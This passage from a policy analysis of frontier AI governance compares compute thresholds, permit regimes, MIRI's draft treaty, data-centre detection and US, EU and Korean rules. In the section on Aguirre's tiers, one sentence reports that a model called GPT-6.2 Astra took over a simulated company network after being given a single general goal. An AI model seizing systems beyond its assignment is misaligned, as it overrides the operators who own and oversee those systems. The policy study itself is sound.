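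They disagree about whether careful work can make much more powerful models safe. Amodei believes it can and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. No current test can settle the question, which is a reason to let an agency lengthen the waiting period, as he proposes, instead of fixing its length in statute.

### China and antitrust

A national speed limit would slow American companies while leaving Chinese ones free to catch up. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, two to four generations would eliminate that lead. With a twofold speed-up, it would take four to eight generations.

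Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, chiefly tighter export controls on AI chips, while seeking cooperation on safety. The US and Chinese governments took a small step in September, when they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of a few months. A much longer delay would require either a larger lead or a Chinese limit that outsiders could verify, and the verification methods are years from ready.

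Antitrust law is the legal obstacle in the United States to a joint promise by AI companies to hold back their models. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and such a promise could look like that kind of agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

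Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Six days after it appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers will need stronger evidence, but even a weak case can make company lawyers wary of further meetings.

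Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their objection is reasonable, because companies could use a broad exemption to delay products or keep prices high in the name of safety.

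A company that delays its own model without consulting its rivals runs little antitrust risk, so Anthropic can wait 14 days on its own. It will not adopt a delay of 60 to 90 days alone, and it cannot safely negotiate one with OpenAI and Google. If Congress required the delay, the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

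## Proposals to stop training until a permit is granted

Under a pause-permit regime, a training run that reaches a threshold stays on hold until an authority allows it. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would slow each new generation of models but let every run go ahead eventually. Several groups have proposed pause-permit regimes, mostly as treaties, but no government has adopted one. Some of the proposals would also ban the largest runs for years.

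### From domestic licences to treaties

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to issue such licences, but Congress did not create it.

A year later, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge described how the United States could move from reports to permits. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, as President Biden's order then required. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually a regulator would have to approve each frontier run before it started, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Release would need a separate decision. The government could deny advanced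 chips to companies that refused oversight. The revocation of Biden's order four months later removed the notification requirement, the first step in the plan.

A national permit does not bind foreign developers, so other authors proposed treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) used principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

### The MIRI draft agreement

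The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for the United States and China to adopt first and other countries to join.

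| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Written approval before the start, then monitoring |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

People could keep using existing models, but a developer could not train a new model with as much compute as GPT-4, which took 21 times the permitted amount, or DeepSeek-R1, which took 3.5 times. Thomson Reuters could not have customised Qwen with 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP either. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

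The monitored band also covers very small projects. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler give, 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000. A university group spending that much would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors present at the data centre. The two governments would need to employ a great many inspectors or raise the band's lower limit.

An Executive Council makes the main decisions by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors runs and updates thresholds. The body's director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

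The two vetoes that make it hard to start a dangerous run also make it hard to investigate one. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site needs the Council's consensus, so either founder could block one on its own territory. Read literally, the draft also lets either founder veto an order to pause one of its own runs. Each country would therefore depend heavily on its own intelligence services, which are expected under the draft to check compliance independently.

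The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, has years of proven success and experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored development project. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Deciding whether they have been met would be a political judgement, so a developer could not satisfy them by passing a test. Either founding country could keep the ban in place by withholding consent. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time.

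### How the numbers fit together

A ban on large training runs is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft requires countries to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

At 40% utilization, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, and 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10^15.

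time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

time to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) = 160 million seconds, or about five years

The largest unmonitored cluster could therefore enter the monitored band in less than three weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the first and two years for the second because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization. Two years is a much smaller margin, though it would still make a secret project very slow.

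The limit on further training is harder to enforce. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months at the slower speed and 73 days at the faster one. They could be used to improve an open model that someone else had already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's reasoning training, which greatly improved V3's performance in mathematics, took at most about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A limit of 10^23 FLOP therefore still allows large gains, and a small cluster could exceed it unnoticed.

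Algorithmic progress would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips. Developers in the monitored band could use only methods on an approved list.

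The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, but without them the compute limits would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden algorithmic advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### Higher caps in other proposals

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would start by banning training runs above a threshold a thousand times higher, 10^27 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues chose the same figure in *A Narrow Path*, which Aguirre describes as a more centralised plan that would put all frontier development under one international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would combine limits built into chips with a worldwide chip register, export controls and production quotas.

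The figures below come from a comparison by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten in *How to Catch a GPU*.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
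| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

Al Ramiah and colleagues are less definite than the table suggests, since they mention 10^25 FLOP only as a figure that proposals often cite. If that is their threshold for a ban, Heron, the hypothetical model with 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, is slightly above it. Heron is far above the threshold at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for it, and Aguirre would start with registration.

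Aguirre counts compute more strictly than the EU does. For a distilled model, he includes the compute used to train its parent model. His limit on computing speed also covers models in use.

Aguirre sorts the models his ban would not cover by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would have to register a model that is strong in two of these before training it. For a model strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training starts. He rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality. GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over a simulated company network after being given a single general goal, would probably count as strong in all three.

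The choice between 10^24 and 10^27 depends on how close present models are to serious danger. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would have allowed every model of 2023 to 2025 in the earlier table, including Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26. But if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok-3, they would have passed the cap about six months later. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent human-level AI unless it is quite low, so he adds the tiers and strict legal liability for harm. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 leaves a much larger safety margin, but it would ban many models that have proved fairly harmless.

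### What a permit would require

Scher and colleagues would have a developer in the monitored band submit all its training code and data, and an estimate of total compute. The authority would see the data under supervision and could not take copies. It would also agree in advance on small changes the developer could make during the run. Belfield would also have the developer describe the abilities and risks it expects, its security measures and its testing plans.

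The authority then needs a standard for its decision. Under Belfield's proposal, the regulator would have to be satisfied that the risk assessment was thorough and that the remaining risks were low. In the MIRI draft, inspectors check that the code uses only approved methods, but either country can also withhold approval without meeting any stated standard, so a developer that followed every rule could still be refused because of an unrelated trade dispute.

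Even a fair regulator would struggle to judge the evidence, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Granting permission in stages makes more sense. Heron's developer might get a permit for the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, with tests of intermediate versions, and then need a second permit before reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning can be brief, an authority that approved both stages together could miss its last useful chance to intervene. The MIRI draft allows part of this, since the technical body can ask for intermediate versions and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities or behaviour.

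The MIRI draft requires written approval and sets no deadline for giving it, so a run cannot start if the authority does not answer. Aguirre would build a similar rule into hardware. Chips in large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" and could stop working if it did not arrive. He thinks current chips already have the features for a first version. Scher and colleagues doubt that these features would stop a determined owner, so they want inspectors on site until better features exist. It seems safer to share their doubt.

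Delay can be expensive. At the price Heim and Koessler use, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $700 million. If it takes 90 days, leaving the chips idle for another 30 would add roughly $230 million. American drug law limits such delays for clinical trials, which a company can generally start 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, though the company still needs explicit approval to sell the drug.

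A regulator's failure to respond is a poor reason to allow a training run that might do irreversible harm, especially when the regulator is short of staff. But a permit law could set a deadline for decisions, require written reasons for a refusal, and send overdue cases to a court or a more senior body. The run would stay on hold in the meantime, but officials could not block it permanently by ignoring the application.

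### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as thresholds fall. Tracking new chips is manageable because a few companies make nearly all advanced ones. Inspectors can cut the power to a known site if all else fails, but they can't monitor a site they don't know about.

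Whether satellites can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. They reliably find those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. In the one open study behind this figure, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

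The next table lists their findings alongside the time each site would need to reach the compute thresholds of three of the proposed bans, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip.

| H100s | Power | Detection | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very likely | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly possible | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
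| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder | 4 weeks | 10 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very hard from outside | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

By this measure, a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP is fairly easy to enforce, because a site small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need more than eight years to reach that threshold. A ban at 10^24 FLOP offers more protection against dangerous models but is far harder to enforce, since 1,000 chips could reach that threshold in a month.

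Sales records, interviews and whistleblowers can help find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner from public information. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods. But the detection estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. The authors could not rule out undeclared sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone made a determined effort to conceal them.

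Scher and colleagues are also cautious about small clusters. They would give countries 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips, but they expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to continue for two years.

### Training across many sites

All these estimates assume that a large run needs many chips in one place. Engineers have usually kept the chips together because they constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. In distributed training, separate groups of chips work on the same model and exchange results less often. Researchers at frontier companies and in smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do this.

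If slow connections between sites did not reduce performance, 63 sites with 16 chips each could match a data centre with about 1,000 chips. The MIRI draft would treat sites working together as one cluster, so the arrangement would be illegal. But an inspector would have to discover the connection between 63 installations that each look legal.

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, considers having governments limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their maximum size or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Lower limits would bring more ordinary users under supervision, and a capable opponent might evade the traffic checks. Barnett thinks advances in distributed training are hard to reverse because researchers cannot unpublish a method. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on distributed training.

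### The case for stopping early

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. No known method can prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If a model turns out to be catastrophically dangerous, a government must watch every cluster that could run it, perhaps indefinitely, which is far harder than stopping the training run would have been.

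Barnett argues that governments should act before it seems necessary, because nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance and some mistakes are hard to reverse. A government can later allow inspections it had refused, but it can hardly undo the discovery of a more efficient algorithm or the public release of a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues also argue that a company that fears disaster may continue training because its rivals would otherwise develop advanced AI first, and that a common ban removes that reason. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

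These figures are opinions and do not show that a pause would reduce the risk. That depends on whether safety research can progress without more capable models to study. The draft would leave today's models available, and they are better subjects than the models of 2023, which Amodei considers too weak to have taught researchers much. But the hardest safety problems may appear only in models that a ban would prevent.

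In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so the main danger lay in training new ones. Their draft is out of date in this respect, because AI has since sped up Anthropic's research significantly. If developers could keep using such models freely during the pause, they might find better algorithms. A treaty signed now would probably need to monitor how companies use their strongest models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than monitoring training.

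### Rivals outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another developer might catch up within a couple of years. They propose denying chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement and pressuring them with sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data centre if they had credible evidence that it was being used to develop superintelligence.

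The nuclear treaty that inspired parts of the draft has slowed the spread of weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Chips wear out and need a complex supply chain, so an embargo on them is more promising than one on software would be. The provision for military force is much more worrying. Evidence about small or hidden sites will often be uncertain, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the draft is meant to prevent. The Council would review an attack only afterwards, and if the United States or China were the attacker, it could apparently veto a finding against itself.

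### Concentrated power and regulatory capture

The draft gives two governments control over a technology that everyone uses. They could amend the treaty without other members' consent, interview researchers and track where some of them work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is distant or impossible, the treaty creates the surveillance without preventing the greater danger. More members on the Council and public reasons for its decisions would help in either case.

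Companies could also turn the system to their advantage, a problem known as regulatory capture. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, but leading companies might favor a permit system that keeps out competitors. They can afford the paperwork, and their experts would probably advise on which methods belong on the approved list. A long ban on training above 10^24 FLOP could help them even more, because they could keep selling models trained with 10^26 FLOP while no newcomer could legally train anything close.

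Belfield replies that a high threshold affects only a few rich companies, for which compliance is a small part of the cost. That argument applies to his proposal but not to a permit required from $7,000 of compute. Published criteria, appeals and limits on officials moving to the companies they regulate would reduce the problem. Regulators might also have to set price or access rules for existing models if the law protected those models from competition for many years.

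### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful abilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. To limit these losses, they would let people use existing models and encourage narrow systems for fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Narrow systems cannot fully replace general models, because much of a general model's value comes from uses its developer never planned. The loss would also grow each year, because the models that developers would otherwise have built would have kept improving.

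Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how much a pause lowers it. Someone who thinks a ten-year halt would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% can accept enormous economic losses that would be unacceptable to someone who puts the risk at one in a million. Aguirre's higher cap causes smaller economic losses if he is right about the danger, but it may give too little protection if he is wrong.

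### When a pause ends

When a pause ends, society could face several generations of AI progress at once. Suppose developers stop large runs for two years but keep buying chips and improving algorithms. If the compute available for the largest possible run grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause could have 25 × 9 = 225 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

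The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting algorithmic research and letting the Council cap chip production. An authority could also raise the threshold in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and test the new models before each increase. The objection is therefore much stronger against a short pause on training alone than against a regime that also limits chips and research.

If the treaty collapsed, countries could quickly resume large training runs. The draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Either country might reasonably fear that the other would use such a switch in an unrelated conflict.

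### Steps short of a treaty

Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after an alarming near miss, and sets out a gradual path. The two governments would start by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure communication channels and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 fits the early part of this path.

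Barnett recommends similar preparation, including better chip tracking and controls that keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. He would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips. These measures would cost far less than a halt. Even if governments never ordered a pause, they could use the chip-tracking records to enforce export controls and check ordinary compute reports.

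## What the regimes share and where they differ

A large American developer already works under several of these rules. It sends notices to the European Commission, publishes a safety framework in California, follows its own capability tiers and may show a model with strong cyber capabilities to federal agencies before release. The table compares the rules in force with one federal bill and two treaty proposals, by Aguirre (a ban above 10^27 FLOP) and by Scher and colleagues (a ban above 10^24 FLOP).

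| Regime | Trigger | Who measures it | Who checks | When the duty starts | Consequence | How the threshold changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Developer | AI Office, mostly from company documents | Within two weeks of the plan or the crossing | Testing, security, incident reports; fines or recall | The Commission amends it |
| California, New York, Illinois | Over 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | State officials; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Mainly at release | Published reports and frameworks; fines | In California, new legislation |
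| South Korea | Over 10^26, plus advanced technology and serious impact | Developer | Science ministry | Throughout the system's life | Risk management; small fines | Presidential decree |
| Company frameworks | Test results | Company | Company leaders, with some outside review | When a model may have reached a tier | Stronger safeguards, sometimes a pause | The company rewrites it |
| US order of June 2026 | Score on a secret cyber test | Federal agencies | No outside body | Before release | Voluntary review, staged access | Officials set it in secret |
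| FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10^26, then revenue and spending | Developer | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest | By release; emergency orders at any time | Reports and audits; suspension in an emergency | An official can raise it |
| Treaty plan, ban above 10^27 | Over 10^25 | Holders of the chips, later the chips themselves | National and international agencies | Before training | Registration or approval, then a ban | An agency can lower it |
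| Treaty draft, ban above 10^24 | Over 10^22 | Developer | Inspectors on site | Before training | Approval and monitoring, then a ban | A technical body, overseen by the two founders |

Nearly every compute rule starts from a figure the developer supplies, and whoever runs a capability test usually also decides what the result means.

The regimes disagree more sharply over how regulators can change the thresholds, as the last column shows. The FRONTIER Act's official could only raise the compute threshold, which helps avoid covering too many harmless models. Aguirre's international agency could lower its limit to compensate for better algorithms, so that fewer dangerous models are missed. The European Commission can change its figure and add benchmarks and other indicators, so the EU could combine compute with measured ability without passing a new law.

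### One run under every regime

Suppose a company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains Kestrel, an invented model with strong hacking abilities. Pre-training takes 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 2.1 × 10^25, for a total of 3 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's price, renting the chips costs about $21 million.

EU law presumes that Kestrel poses systemic risk. Even with the 30% margin of error, its compute is at least 2.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A rule that counted only pre-training would not have covered the model. The company must notify the Commission and could argue that Kestrel trails the leading models, though the cyber results would make that hard to prove. If it ignored its duties, the maximum fine would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is less than that. This is more than 7% of its revenue, a larger share than a giant company would face.

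Kestrel's training compute is less than a third of the threshold in the American states and South Korea, so the company has no duties under their frontier rules, not even to publish a release report. If it trained a successor with four times as much compute, it would have only the states' lighter duties, because it earns less than $500 million.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would not cover Kestrel either. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's emergency orders apply only to frontier models, and so does its ban on other federal restrictions imposed for the same reason. The Commerce Secretary therefore could not suspend Kestrel under the bill, but officials could still try to restrict it with the export controls they used against Anthropic in June.

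*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would eventually cover start-ups. Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Both complaints can be right, because a law can cover many models and still require little of their developers.

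The voluntary review under the June order would apply only if Kestrel passed the cutoff on the secret cyber test and, according to the leaked framework, only if the company kept the parameters private.

Kestrel's capability tier also depends on test results. Neither its compute total nor a short test can show whether it belongs in OpenAI's High or Critical tier. No American law would require a company of this size to adopt such tiers, so the EU requirement to evaluate the model may be the only legal reason to determine its tier.

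Some of the treaty proposals would allow the training run on conditions, and others would prohibit it. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence, and Aguirre would require registration or approval, depending on what abilities the company expected the model to have. *How to Catch a GPU* also lists a proposal to ban training at 10^25, a third of Kestrel's total. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would not let the company finish pre-training, which alone takes nine times the permitted compute. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025 under this agreement, whatever the models' hacking abilities.

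### A worked example of two-stage screening

Heim and Koessler advised filtering by compute and then testing for capability. The arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

In a hypothetical year, developers complete 1,000 training runs, 10 of which produce dangerous models. A compute filter flags 40 runs, including 9 of those 10. A capability test of the flagged models then detects 8 of the 9 dangerous ones.

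dangerous models missed = 10 × (1 − 9/10 × 8/9) = 2

Assume also that the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and that strict safeguards apply to every model that the last stage flags.

| Method | Capability tests | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models under strict safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter alone | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Capability test alone | 1,000 | About 1.1 | About 50 |
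| Filter, then test | 40 | 2 | About 2 |

Using two stages misses more dangerous models than using either stage alone, because each stage can miss some. But testers do only 4% of the work that testing every model would take, and far fewer harmless models are put under strict safeguards. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the safeguards. If they are narrow, a regulator could reasonably apply them to all 40 flagged runs and skip the second stage. If the safeguard is an order to stop training, skipping the second stage would mean 31 mistaken orders a year, which would be very costly.

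Now suppose that algorithms improve and the filter still flags 40 runs but catches fewer of the dangerous ones.

| Dangerous runs the filter flags | Missed after both stages | Extra tests for each additional dangerous model found by testing every run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.0 | 1,080 |
| 7 of 10 | 3.8 | 360 |
| 5 of 10 | 5.6 | 216 |
| 3 of 10 | 7.3 | 154 |

If the filter fails to flag five dangerous models, even a perfect test will miss them. The regulator could instead lower the threshold. If flagging 200 runs meant the filter again caught 9 of 10 dangerous models, the total missed would return to 2, but this would require five times as many tests.

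The last column shows when it might be worth abandoning the filter and testing every run. If a full assessment costs $1 million, testing every run costs about $1.1 billion for each additional dangerous model found when the filter works well, and $216 million when it catches only half. The American state laws set the threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion. Most dangerous models would probably never cause that much harm, but the comparison gives a sense of how quickly the case for testing every run strengthens as the filter decays. The shortage of qualified testers would also make testing every run harder.

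The calculation assumes that the test works equally well on the runs that the filter missed, which is doubtful. A small model that becomes dangerous only when it uses a lot of computation on each answer would fall below the compute threshold, and a tester who cuts every attempt short would also miss it. If the one dangerous run that escaped the filter were of this kind, testing all 1,000 models would miss two dangerous models, no better than the two-stage method.

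Regulators can also add another route into the second stage, such as ordinary benchmark scores. If those scores flagged 30 more runs, including half of the dangerous ones that a poor filter had missed, then 70 tests would miss about 3.3 dangerous models instead of 5.6. The EU's power to designate models below 10^25 could serve this purpose, provided the AI Office checks benchmark results routinely rather than waiting for an alert.

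### Early and late action

A model's training compute is known earlier than its capabilities, so the timing of a regime's check matters a great deal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, now before Congress or in draft, that place the check at different times: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and one Republican support. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, though the July version of FRONTIER would have. MONITOR requires approval before release. SAFE requires tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before release, so it covers the period of internal use, which most current rules leave to the developer.

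SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. The center could require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as the power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers are the closest any of the bills comes to Amodei's speed limit.

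But most of SAFE's duties would start 18 months after it became law. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that requires 10^26 FLOP when the bill becomes law would require about 1.9 × 10^25 when those duties began, less than Kestrel used. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would apply almost immediately, but it would help only if someone noticed the danger without the tests.

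### Who does the checking

Developers have the best information about their models and the strongest reason to interpret it favourably. In the screening example, if developers ran the tests themselves and missed a third of the dangerous models instead of a ninth, the two-stage method would miss four models instead of two. An outside tester with poor access would do no better, so independent testers need access to the model and the records.

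The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations. Anthropic's October draft was much looser because it let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the LawAI lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects such auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Licensing auditors reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it while the developer still chooses the verifier. Using government evaluators avoids the problem, but the government has to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more.

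The White House has acted without a statute. Its accord with six companies set no date for hiring outside auditors, but the SI Force, a White House body, has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them, as Hashim and colleagues report. A hurried appointment may meet the deadline without much scrutiny.

Treaties need the most demanding checks, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all the international proposals it reviews depend on technical mechanisms that governments cannot yet rely on.

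### Disclosure and the power to stop

Neither California's disclosure duties nor the EU's keep a model off the market, but they differ in who receives the information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California's release reports go on the developer's website, while comparable EU documents go to regulators. Publication lets outside researchers find mistakes, but a company can give a regulator details that would help attackers if published.

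Companies disagree about whether a failed test should block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two plans published eight days apart. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a release. Anthropic proposed a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a release. By October, Anthropic's draft bill had moved the decision to a federal court, which would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of a blocking order to the developer, its users and the public. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available.

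The arrangements lead to different outcomes when nobody acts. Kestrel would stay unreleased under MONITOR's licence until officials approved it, whereas it would stay available under Anthropic's draft until a judge ruled.

SAFE also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would take that liability seriously. Kestrel's developer could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less, and preventing harm would have to depend more on insurance or a prior check.
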